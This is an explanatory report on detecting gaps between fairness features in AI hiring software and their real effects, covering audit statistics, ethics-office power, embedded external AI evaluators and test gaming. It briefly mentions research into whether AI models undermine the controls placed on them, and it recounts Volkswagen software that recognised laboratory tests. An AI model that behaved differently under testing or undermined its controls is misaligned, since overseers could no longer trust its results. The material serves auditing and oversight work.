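The formula is better for comparing designs than for forecasting how many employers will succeed, because nobody knows the real chances to within 0.1 and errors of that size change the result substantially. For the optional dashboard, raising all four chances by 0.1 would give a result of about 0.13, and lowering them all by 0.1 would give about 0.02.

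### What the formula hides

The formula works only if each chance describes the employers that reached that step, so filling it in with averages from different surveys can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all employers are committed and have a 0.9 chance of completing each step, while the other half are indifferent and have a 0.3 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.6, and multiplying four of those gives 0.13. The true chance of completing all four is 0.33, because nearly all the successes come from committed employers, who tend to complete every step.

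A change to one step can also affect the others. An employer that fears a delayed launch might never switch on a gated feature, and engineers under pressure to pass might level down. Suppose the gate lowers the first chance from 0.6 to 0.3 and the last from 0.5 to 0.4. The result is about 0.10, which is still higher than the optional dashboard's but removes most of the gate's advantage.

The result isn't a success rate for the feature either. If an employer sees that its model has a selection-rate ratio of 0.97 and rightly leaves the model alone, the formula counts the feature as having changed nothing. It also treats a change of one interview the same as a change of 1,000, and it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

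Some features work without anyone reading a metric or deciding to act, as LinkedIn's ranking software did when it adjusted the order of candidates. Only the first and last terms matter for these features. With the invented figures, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, or 0.45 if turning the feature on by default raised the first term to 0.9. But people who read results can also catch mistakes, so removing them could lower the last term, especially if the vendor has promised, as accessiBe did, that the software will keep the customer compliant.

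A test can work before anyone runs it, because engineers who know that a release gate is coming may build a more careful model. The gate would then never block anything, and someone reading its records might conclude that it was useless.

### Predictions for five designs

The table applies the evidence to five common designs. "Confidence" means confidence in the prediction of where the sequence will break, not in whether the feature is worth having.

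| Design | Likely break | Supporting evidence | Confidence | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional dashboard | Before anyone acts. Staff don't run it on most models, or they see a bad ratio and leave the model alone. | Surveys of fairness testing; interviews with ethics workers | High | Within a year, most buyers test most of their live models and fix most of those that fail. |
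| Mitigation on by default | Outcomes. The software meets its target, but side effects or later decisions cancel much of the benefit. | LinkedIn's rankings, Meta's ad system, accessiBe's plug-in | Medium | Most customers switch it off, or a randomized trial finds more hires from the disadvantaged group without fewer hires overall. |
| Release gate | Outcomes. Models pass the test, but hiring changes much less than the ratio does. | Meta's settlement; the arithmetic of multi-stage hiring | Medium | Employers with a gate hire clearly more people from the disadvantaged group than similar employers without one. |
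| Explanation shown to operators | Outcomes. Operators read it but don't get better at catching the model's errors. | Controlled experiments | High for accuracy, low for fairness | In a randomized trial, experienced recruiters overrule more of the model's errors without rejecting more of its good advice. |
| Explanation given to affected people | Action. The explanation is false, incomplete or about something the person can't change. | Audits of Facebook and TikTok | Low to medium | People who receive specific reasons successfully challenge more decisions, or qualify sooner, than people who receive general ones. |

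The prediction about optional dashboards is the safest because surveys, interviews and the buyback research all support it. It is also the most likely to become outdated. Fairness testing appears to have become more routine at large technology companies since 2023, so the prediction may fail there before it fails at ordinary employers.

The case for leaving mitigation on by default rests heavily on evidence from consent pop-ups. An engineer preparing a hiring model has more reason to examine the settings than someone trying to read a web page, and might turn mitigation off if it made the model less accurate. US vendors may also avoid turning it on by default in hiring software, because a correction that uses race or sex directly could break the law against separate cutoff scores for different groups. A vendor could more safely remove an input such as months out of work, but someone would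 first have to show that it was irrelevant to the job.

The gate's weakness is that it controls only the model, not the whole hiring process, but it should still improve the measured ratio more often than an optional dashboard. A less certain risk is that employers will apply the gate to few models, much as New York employers can decide that the bias-audit law doesn't cover their software. The evidence is also limited, because Meta's settlement set a target for a whole advertising system and provides no comparison of similar teams with and without a gate.

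The prediction about operators is little help in judging fairness between groups, which the experiments didn't measure. The prediction for affected people is even weaker, because a lender legally required to give specific reasons may do better than a social media company explaining an ad.

### Does software behave like a policy?

The theory of decoupling came from studies of schools, hospitals and other organizations whose policies depended on people to carry them out, much as a No Smoking sign depends on smokers to obey it. Software can enforce a rule automatically. If a release gate blocks a model, an engineer can't deploy it through that system. This is a strong reason to expect release gates to work better than written policies.

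Someone still decides where the gate applies, sets its threshold and has the power to override it. Consent software shows how much those choices matter. Vendors' products can typically detect a browser's opt-out signal and apply it automatically, yet fewer than half of the sites Aziz and Wilson checked recorded the signal. Programs can also become decoupled from each other, so that one records a visitor's opt-out while another keeps loading tracking pixels.

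Software also logs its own use. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to protect a gap between policy and practice by avoiding inspection, but inspection is harder to avoid when a dashboard stores the date of every test. Managers who know that a court or regulator could obtain the log may act on a bad ratio sooner, or they may leave the feature off. The theory doesn't predict which response will be more common, but comparing employers that keep detailed logs with similar ones that don't would help answer that.

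A vendor can also change thousands of customers' defaults in one update, while a school or hospital can change only its own policies. Three vendors had about 60% of the consent-software market in Dimova and colleagues' sample. Nouwens and colleagues therefore suggested that regulators could focus on the vendors. If a large AI platform turned on a well-designed test for everyone, adoption could rise much faster than studies of individual organizations suggest. The history of consent pop-ups gives little sign that vendors will do this without pressure.

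*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) questions the idea of a gap between principles and practice. It draws on interviews with 14 people who develop, study or govern AI for fighting human trafficking. The participants shared a broad commitment to ending exploitation, so indifference can't easily explain why their practices differed so much.

Two participants who were trying to help victims had opposing views of traceable data. One, whose organization built a chatbot for possible victims, saw it as a danger. The organization assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot had no accounts, didn't collect internet addresses and included a quick-exit button. The other participant, who investigated trafficking online, saw traceable data as a way to find people in need. This participant wanted to combine as much data as possible and called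 protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause".

Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle requires as they deal with particular data, users and problems. A concern can disappear because nobody notices it, because something else seems more important, because nobody has the authority to act, or because the finished system addresses only part of it. One investigator had almost nothing to say when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. A technology developer saw ethical questions but thought they were the responsibility of whoever used the technology.

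The same thing could happen at the fictional employer. A recruiter might think fairness means ignoring group membership, an engineer might want qualified people from both groups to have the same chance, and a lawyer might care mainly about the 0.80 benchmark. All three could be sincere and still disagree about whether the dashboard had worked. The five steps start with a feature that somebody has already bought, so they miss any harm that nobody thought to measure.

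But the idea of a gap can still be useful. A principle such as fairness can change meaning as people work with it, while a feature that computes a selection-rate ratio has a definite function, and the employer either ran it on a model or didn't. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also identify points where a concern can be lost, which is compatible with a sequence of steps that can fail.

The study relies on people's descriptions of their own work. The researchers didn't observe the systems in use or interview survivors, so the study can't show which approach helped victims most. It does give a reason to ask what each person thought a feature was for before calling its failure decoupling. That would be much easier to judge if people at the employer agreed on a written purpose for the feature before the purchase.

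## Detecting decoupling from inside an organization

An investigator can compare a written purpose with the records. If the fictional employer bought its dashboard to help decide which models to release, its files should show that staff ran the metric before releases and sometimes changed their plans because of the result. An employee, an auditor or a regulator can look for those signs without asking anyone how much they care about fairness.

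### A test for each step

Each of the five steps leaves records, but a bad result at any of them can have an innocent explanation.

| Step | Records | Bad sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | Contracts, software inventory, the employer's policy | The policy promises bias tests, but the employer has no software that can run them | Staff use a free toolkit, which leaves no invoice |
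| Switched on | List of live models, configuration files, usage logs | The metric ran on three of 20 models | Engineers compute the ratio in their own code |
| Read | Access logs, meeting minutes | Nobody with the power to stop a release opened the report | Someone presented the number at a meeting |
| Acted on | Tickets, release decisions, later versions of the model | Engineers change failing models no more often than passing ones | Reviewers found that the disparities were due to chance or a real job requirement |
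| Outcomes changed | Interviews, offers and hires by group | Group B does no better after mitigation | The mix of applicants changed at the same time |

The investigator should first check that the product named in the policy still exists. Once Google shuts down Vertex Explainable AI in March 2027, any policy that relies on it will describe a check nobody can run.

The list of live models should come from the servers or the cloud bill, because a list from the ethics team would leave out any model that nobody had told the team about. The configuration files show whether the metric ran on real applicants with real group labels or on sample data from a tutorial. A count of tested models understates the problem if the employer tested three minor models but skipped the résumé screener. An empty log doesn't prove that no tests were run, because lawyers sometimes commission bias tests separately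 to keep the results confidential.

An access log records that an account opened a report, but the account may belong to a script or an AI agent, so the time of access is more informative. A manager who first opened the report a week after approving the release can't have used it to decide. The investigator can also ask whoever approved the release what the 0.70 compares, and what result would have made them refuse.

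The fourth step needs a comparison between models that failed the test and models that passed. Suppose 20 models fell below 0.80 on their first test and engineers changed six of them before release, but they also changed 15 of the 50 models that passed. Both rates are 30%, so failing the test made no visible difference. If engineers had changed 70% of the failing models, that would be much better evidence that someone was using the metric.

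A sample of closed tickets can show why changes did or didn't happen. A ticket closed with "accepted risk" and no name suggests nobody made a decision. Release records show whether a bad ratio ever delayed or stopped a launch, and who overrode the gate when one didn't. If the gate has never blocked a model because engineers now prepare for it, the ratios on first tests should have risen since the employer introduced the gate.

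Mitigation can also disappear after a release. If the engineers remove the input "months out of work" from the model but not from the program that retrains it each quarter, the input will return at the next update. The investigator should therefore examine the version that is live three months later.

All of these signs are easier to fake once staff know that someone is counting them. For example, a manager can open every report without reading any of them. The tests work best on records that people created before they expected an investigation.

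### Ratios just above 0.80

A release gate at 0.80 gives engineers a reason to adjust the test until the model passes. With enough reports, an investigator can look for signs of this. Suppose the files contain 14 final ratios between 0.78 and 0.82, with 12 above 0.80 and two below. If the gate had no effect on the results, each ratio would be about equally likely to fall on either side, and 12 or more of the 14 would fall above 0.80 only about 0.6% of the time.

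A gate that works also produces this pile, because engineers improve a failing model until it passes and then move on to other work. To tell the difference, the investigator has to compare each model's first test with its last. If the engineers changed the model and more people from group B got through, the gate worked. If the model stayed the same and only the test period or the definition of the groups changed, someone was probably adjusting the test until the model passed.

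Shopping for a passing result is easy when the tests are small. Suppose a model selects 30% of group A and 22.5% of group B in the long run, a ratio of 0.75. If an engineer tests it on 200 applicants from each group, it will reach the passing score of 0.80 by luck about 35% of the time. An engineer who tests it on three different months and reports the best result will get a pass about 73% of the time. Running the same model on the next month's applicants would expose this, because a ratio that was high by luck tends to drop when the test is repeated.

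Ratios can also pile up at 0.80 because of arithmetic. A ratio of 0.796 rounds to 0.80. Small counts also tend to produce simple fractions, so an employer that selects five people from group A and four from an equally large group B gets exactly 0.80. Recomputing every ratio from the original counts removes the rounding problem, and leaving out the smallest tests reduces the effect of small counts.

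Even if scores don't cluster near the pass mark, that doesn't clear the employer, which could be aiming for 0.85 or filing only the reports that passed. Comparing the filed reports with the list of live models would reveal any missing reports.

### Comparing outcomes with the feature on and off

Records can show that group B did better after mitigation, but not that mitigation caused the improvement. The strongest test is to randomly assign each new applicant to the original or the mitigated model. A new job site or a change in the labor market then affects both arms of the trial alike. Each arm should have its own share of the interview places, so that applicants in different arms don't compete with each other.

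The main obstacle is size. Suppose mitigation raises group B's selection rate from 21% to 24%. The number of group B applicants needed in each arm is approximately:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the selection rate without mitigation (0.21) and p₂ is the rate with it (0.24). The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if mitigation did nothing, the trial would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. The term in square brackets reflects how much the two rates vary by chance.

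**n = 7.84 × (0.1659 + 0.1824) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,030**

Two arms would need about 6,070 group B applicants, but the employer has only 5,000. With 2,500 in each arm, its chance of detecting the improvement falls to about 72%, so a mitigation that works could easily produce a disappointing result.

Detecting smaller effects requires far more applicants. The employer's retrained model raised group B's selection rate only to 23%, and detecting that would take about 6,720 group B applicants per arm. Changes in hiring are even harder to detect because hires are rarer. If one in five selected applicants gets a job, a rise in selection from 21% to 24% becomes a rise in hiring from 4.2% to 4.8%, which takes about 18,700 group B applicants per arm to detect.

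Measuring the gap between the two groups' interview rates can reduce the number of applicants needed to detect an effect. If the number of interview places is fixed and the groups are the same size, a three-point gain for group B means a three-point loss for group A, so the gap shrinks by six points. Detecting this change takes about 1,650 applicants from each group per arm, which the employer has. But the gap also shrinks under leveling down, so the employer would still need to report each group's own rate.

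A trial like this also means using the original model on half of the applicants after someone has found a problem with it, which is hard to defend if the evidence against the model is already strong. It is easier to justify when the employer can't switch every job to the new model at once and has to choose an order anyway, since it could choose that order at random. Randomizing by job would require more applicants, because people who apply for the same job also face the same recruiter and so provide less information than the same number of applicants spread across many jobs.

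### Scoring the same applicants twice

The employer can avoid most of these problems by scoring every applicant with both models and acting on only one score. Engineers call this running a model in shadow mode. Suppose that, among 5,000 group B applicants, the mitigated model would select 200 whom the original rejects and reject 50 whom the original selects. Group B would have a net gain of 150 people selected, which raises its selection rate by three percentage points.

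If that pattern is typical, about 430 group B applicants would be enough to detect it with the same power, compared with 6,070 in the randomized trial. This test needs fewer applicants because it runs both models on the same people, as Upstart wanted to do with its lending models. Nobody's application depends on the second score, so the employer can run the test before deciding whether to change anything.

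Shadow scoring shows only what the software would do. Recruiters never see the second shortlist, so the test can't show whether they would interview the people on it or whether those people would have done the job well. It can't test explanations at all, because nobody sees them.

Shadow scoring can also be done just for show. An employer might run a fairer model in the background for two years and present its ratio every quarter without ever using the model to make decisions. The innocent explanation is that the fairer model predicts less accurately, so the investigator should ask for the accuracy comparison and the rule for deciding when to switch.

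The employer can combine the two methods by using shadow scoring to find the 250 group B applicants on whom the models disagree, then randomly assigning which model's decision counts for each of them. The other 4,750 get the same decision either way and would only add noise. Among the 250, the mitigated model selects 80% and the original selects 20%. If one in five selected applicants is hired, the hiring rates would be 16% and 4%. The employer could detect that difference with about 95 people per arm instead of 18,700.

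If recruiters reject the newly selected applicants, the difference in hiring will be much smaller than expected, and the employer will know to examine the interviews. This works only if the recruiters can't tell which model chose each applicant. The employer should do the same for group A to see who loses a place.

### Whether the ethics office has power

Even a successful trial changes little if nobody can insist that the employer use the better model. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) set out a framework for telling whether a company's ethics office has that kind of power or is merely symbolic. They judge the office by its observable actions rather than the company's intentions.

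Their account of power comes from a 1971 theory about departments within organizations. An office has power if it helps the organization cope with uncertainty, if others can't easily replace it, and if it is central. An office is central if its work is tied to that of other departments and the organization's main work would quickly suffer if the office stopped. At the fictional employer, an office that must sign off on every hiring model would be central, but one that runs an annual ethics day would not.

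Their main example is Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on March 26, 2019. It was meant to advise Google on hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year, and Google's development teams could ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days because employees and outsiders criticized its membership.

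By the framework's standard, Google's council was peripheral because closing it disrupted nothing. But it closed before it could advise on anything, so the judgment that Google would have ignored it is a prediction, though a reasonable one, based on the council's design. A council that gave advice for several years and never changed a product would be stronger evidence.

Biddle and colleagues divide their questions into three groups. One is about whether the office is genuine, for example whether it turns stated values into specific requirements for development teams. Another is about power, including whether projects need the office's approval and whether the office has ever refused it. The remaining questions cover the office's budget, staff and access to information, and who can dismiss its members.

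The questions cover resources because an office with power can still fail. It may be too small to monitor a large company, or it may waive reviews when a deadline is close. In the worst case, managers co-opt it, and it uses its power to hide misconduct.

The most useful question an insider can ask is whether the ethics office has ever refused approval, because a company can describe an excellent approval process even if it has approved everything. A refusal leaves a record and means the company gave something up.

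Outsiders often can't see those records, so Biddle and colleagues add that a company that advertises its ethics owes good-faith answers to people who ask about it, and that a failure to answer is a reason to suspect ethics washing. They accept that the suspicion may be wrong. A company facing a lawsuit, for instance, may stay silent on its lawyers' advice. A detailed answer is also weak evidence unless records support it, because a press office or a language model can write one in minutes.

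The framework goes too far in treating power as both necessary and sufficient for an office to be more than symbolic. Some of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had little authority but changed products by getting involved early and persuading people. A co-opted office has plenty of authority but may use it to do harm. Power is better treated as strong evidence that an office matters, and evaluators should still check what happened to the products.

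An ethics office can also lose power over time. Biddle and colleagues expect such an office to become important when customers, governments or powerful people inside the company demand ethical conduct. An office that could stop a release in 2024 because managers feared a regulator may have since lost that ability, even if its charter and staff are the same.

### What prosecutors ask

US prosecutors face a similar problem when they investigate a company and decide how much credit its compliance program deserves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists three "fundamental questions" for them: whether the program is well designed, whether it has enough resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors judge each case individually, considering the company's size, industry and other circumstances, so there is no passing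 score.

The September 2024 update added questions about AI, including how a company assesses the effect of new technologies on its ability to comply with criminal law (Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Expects Companies to Minimize Risk of AI Blunders, Misconduct* (2024)). Nicole Argentieri, a senior department official, said prosecutors would also want to know whether companies test that their technology works as intended. Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* reported that the update also added a question about whether companies encourage employees to report misconduct or "employ practices that chill reporting."

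| | Biddle and colleagues | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Does the office turn stated values into specific requirements? | Is the program well designed? |
| Power | Can the office refuse approval, and has it done so? | Does the program have enough resources and power? |
| Results | Do other departments follow the office's requirements? | Does the program work in practice? |
| Evidence | Whatever the company shares or an observer can find | Records that prosecutors can demand |

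The biggest difference is in the results row. An ethics office could have real power and make every department follow its rules, yet still enforce a metric that helps nobody. It would do well under Biddle and colleagues' framework, which mostly detects policy–practice decoupling. Checking whether the program works in practice should expose the problem, because that check covers means–ends decoupling.

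The department's guidance has weaknesses for this purpose. It is for criminal investigations, and most disputes over hiring discrimination are civil, so prosecutors will seldom ask an employer these questions about its screening model. They also judge whether a program "works" by whether it prevents and detects crime. The questions are public, so companies can prepare the paperwork in advance, and Edelman's research on judges shows how easily officials can mistake paperwork for results. An employer could still use the last question and answer it by comparing outcomes with the feature on and off.

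### Who gets to see the records

An employee can often open the logs but may risk their job by sharing them. A regulator can demand records but has to know what to ask for, and an auditor sees only what the contract allows. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried placing outside evaluators inside their companies. These evaluators study dangerous capabilities and behavior in advanced AI, not fairness in hiring, but someone auditing a fairness feature would face similar limits.

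Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a case for inside access that closely resembles the argument about decoupling. It points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. An outsider who tests only the finished model can't tell whether the company monitors every use of it, or what the company does when it notices something worrying. Similarly, testing the employer's screening model would not reveal whether anyone reads the results.

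Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team of six has company equipment, workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions.

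The power to redact mattered a great deal in November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

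The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster (White, 2026). White refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Parliament therefore has to trust METR's judgment on the points where the evidence matters most.

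There is some reason to trust METR. On the day it published its report, it also published a review of Anthropic's own account of the risks from automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably have left that out.

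Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The published disagreement is evidence that these ties don't keep METR quiet, but it doesn't answer the point about authority, because METR still depends on others to act on its warnings.

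OpenAI's program began a month after Anthropic's and is more tightly defined. Four organizations each examine an agreed topic (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). A team from the research organization Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

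In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the program itself but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

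These restrictions would seriously hinder anyone looking for decoupling. An investigator would learn from internal messages and unplanned conversations whether a manager deliberately left a metric off or everyone was waiting for someone else to run it. An employee is less likely to explain which it was if they know that the company will hear about the conversation first.

Apollo Research did secure what it calls "meta-transparency," the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. An auditor of the fictional employer could ask for the same right and use it to report, for example, that the employer had supplied logs for 17 of its 20 models and refused to let the auditor interview recruiters. The employer would also have a weaker case for redactions than an AI developer. Publishing the share of group B applicants who got an interview would not help a competitor build a better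 model, and a total for 5,000 people need not identify any of them.

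## Detecting decoupling from outside an organization

Applicants, journalists and researchers usually can't see an employer's logs or question its recruiters. But they can compare what the employer publishes with records it doesn't control, such as government penalties. They can also submit test applications to the employer's hiring system and check the results.

### Counting words and counting people

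The largest comparison of this kind, *Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024), examined workforce diversity at nearly all US public companies from 2008 to 2021. It counted diversity-related terms in three kinds of companies' filings with the securities regulator. The median company used three such terms a year. The workforce data came from Revelio Labs, a firm that collects online profiles and estimates people's sex and race from their names and locations. The paper defined diversity as the share of a company's US employees who were women or not white.

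Each year they ranked every company from 1 to 100 on both measures, then subtracted the diversity rank from the disclosure rank. A company that disclosed the most (100) and had the least diverse workforce (1) would score 99. They called any company with a score above zero a "diversity washer".

Companies with diverse workforces talked about diversity slightly more, but the makeup of the workforce explained less than 1% of the variation in how much companies talked about it. Talk about diversity grew about fivefold over the period, while average workforce diversity rose only a little.

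Washers had about 38% higher odds of a discrimination penalty in a given year. If 2.2% of other companies received one, about 3% of washers would. The share of women and non-white people among washers' junior employees also fell relative to similar companies, by about 0.7 percentage points within a year and 1.4 within three. This relative decline is evidence against the charitable view that washers were announcing goals they had not yet reached.

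Two commercial firms that rate companies on social and environmental performance nevertheless scored washers higher, by about 12% at one firm and 1.5% at the other. Both rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. Companies that talked more got higher ratings, and the ratings had no visible relationship to the diversity of the workforce. Funds that invest on social grounds also held slightly more stock in washers, by about 0.06 percentage points.

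These results describe large groups of companies and are a poor basis for accusing any one of them. About half of the sample counts as washers because the cutoff is zero. A company ranked 51st for talk and 50th for diversity gets the label, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff has no special meaning. Many of the results also lost statistical significance when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. The study is therefore better evidence about which kinds of company talk too much than about what happens after a company starts talking more. Workforce share is also an incomplete measure of fair treatment, since a chain of nursing homes could employ mostly women and still refuse to promote them.

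### Publishing the harmless numbers

A company can also mislead people with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) measured this for the environmental reports of 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. The measure is the difference between two ratios:

**Selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of environmental damage those indicators cover**

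An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel gives the example of a railroad that releases 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 account for only 51% of the damage from all 27, the railroad's score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. It looks open even though the five pollutants it left out do nearly half the damage.

The same formula would work for the fictional employer. Suppose it publishes selection-rate ratios for 16 of its 20 hiring models (80%), but those 16 handle only 30% of its applicants. Its score would be 0.50, and a reader would have good reason to ask about the other four models.

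The companies that did the most environmental damage were less selective about what they disclosed, especially in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties. Marquis and colleagues think scrutiny explains this, because a heavy polluter that hides its worst figures is more likely to get caught. If so, full disclosure doesn't show that a company has a clean record. For example, an employer that has just faced a discrimination lawsuit might publish more complete figures than one that nobody has investigated.

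The score doesn't distinguish a company that publishes nothing from one that publishes everything, since both score zero. The damage figures are also estimates, which an environmental data firm calculated largely from each company's sales in each industry, so a factory that is much cleaner than its competitors could look about as harmful as they do.

### Scoring AI companies on their documents

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen technology companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, including on safety testing, security and research into bias. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights,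 the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published, deliberately excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A zero therefore means that they found no adequate document, and the company may still have acted. Most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. A score can also be too high, since a company could earn the point for "empowering" its safety team by describing a team that nobody listens to. The scores measure how well companies documented their commitments, not whether they kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require disclosures that outsiders can verify.

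*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. It added companies, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that several indicators became harder to satisfy. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher. Mistral, whose score dropped by 37 points, didn't submit one in 2025. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

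Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, also reviewed what 13 model providers had published about the effects of their models, using more than 150 documents (AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026)). The table compares what the four scored studies used as evidence:

| Study | Evidence of words | Evidence of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Diversity terms in financial filings | Estimated workforce, government penalties |
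| Marquis and colleagues | Published pollution figures | Damage estimated from sales and industry |
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own documents | None |
| Wan and colleagues | Companies' documents and reports to the index | None, except disclosure itself |

The last column is hard to fill for AI fairness. Baker and colleagues could estimate who worked at a company from online profiles, but no comparable source shows whom the company's software rejected. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the standardized data needed to track fairness and explainability over time don't exist. Outsiders who want evidence of a company's conduct will often have to produce it themselves.

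### Résumés sent to employers that praise diversity

For decades, researchers have tested employers for discrimination by sending them made-up applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's race or sex. In *Whitened Résumés*, Kang and colleagues (2016) used this method to check whether employers with diversity statements discriminated less.

The researchers first interviewed students from racial minorities, some of whom "whitened" their résumés, for example by using an English-sounding first name or leaving out membership of a Black engineering society. In a laboratory study, minority applicants did this less when the employer presented itself as valuing diversity, because they trusted that claim.

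The researchers then sent out 1,600 made-up résumés. About 25% of Black applicants with fully whitened résumés heard back from employers, compared with 10% of those who left the racial cues in. For Asian applicants, the figures were 21% and 11.5%. This gap was no smaller at employers with pro-diversity statements, so an applicant who trusted such a statement and stopped whitening would have been less likely to hear back.

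This is strong evidence that applicants could learn little from the statements about how employers would treat them, but it doesn't show that employers with statements discriminated more than the others. Full whitening changed both the name and the listed experience, so the largest gaps reflect reactions to both. Because the résumés went to many different employers, the study can't be used to identify which ones discriminated.

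Auditing a single employer takes far more applications. If the employer calls back 25% of one group and 23% of the other, an auditor would need about 7,100 applications from each group to detect the difference reliably, according to the sample-size formula for the employer's randomized trial. Any recruiter would notice 14,000 extra applications, but software can process that many in an afternoon.

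### Volkswagen on the road

The best-known case of outsiders exposing a gap between official results and real behavior involved diesel cars. Regulators tested them in a laboratory, on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, had commissioned the work.

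One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

The road tests showed the gap but not its cause. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars. Regulators kept testing, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognized the laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only during that test. The engineers did not need the company's permission or source code, because they could measure the pollutant and compare it with the legal limit.

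An auditor may likewise test a different version of an AI system from the one that makes real decisions. Hiring is also harder to judge than exhaust emissions, because no law sets a maximum gap in results between applicants with different names.

### How to test an AI hiring system

The résumé method carries over to software with few changes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that moving to language models changes only what the auditor is testing. The auditor writes a résumé, makes a copy with a name that suggests a different group, submits both for the same job and compares the results. Several controls make the comparison more reliable:

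| Control | Problem it deals with |
|---|---|
| Use résumés close to the pass mark | If every résumé passes or every one fails, a name can't change the result |
| Use many names for each group | A single name can also suggest age, income or education |
| Keep all other wording identical | The system may be reacting to a phrase instead of the name |
| Submit some identical résumés twice | A language model can give different answers to the same request |
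| Include some clearly unqualified applicants | A system that picks people at random would look fair |
| Choose the main outcome in advance | An auditor who checks 20 outcomes will probably find a gap in one by luck |

Only the pairs in which the two versions get different results show which group the system favors. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs. The system treats both versions the same way in 940 pairs, selects only the group A version in 40 and selects only the group B version in 20. Group A's selection rate is then two percentage points higher. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether a 40–20 split could easily be luck:

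**(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 361 / 60 ≈ 6.0**

If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A split of 33 to 27 would give a value of only 0.4.

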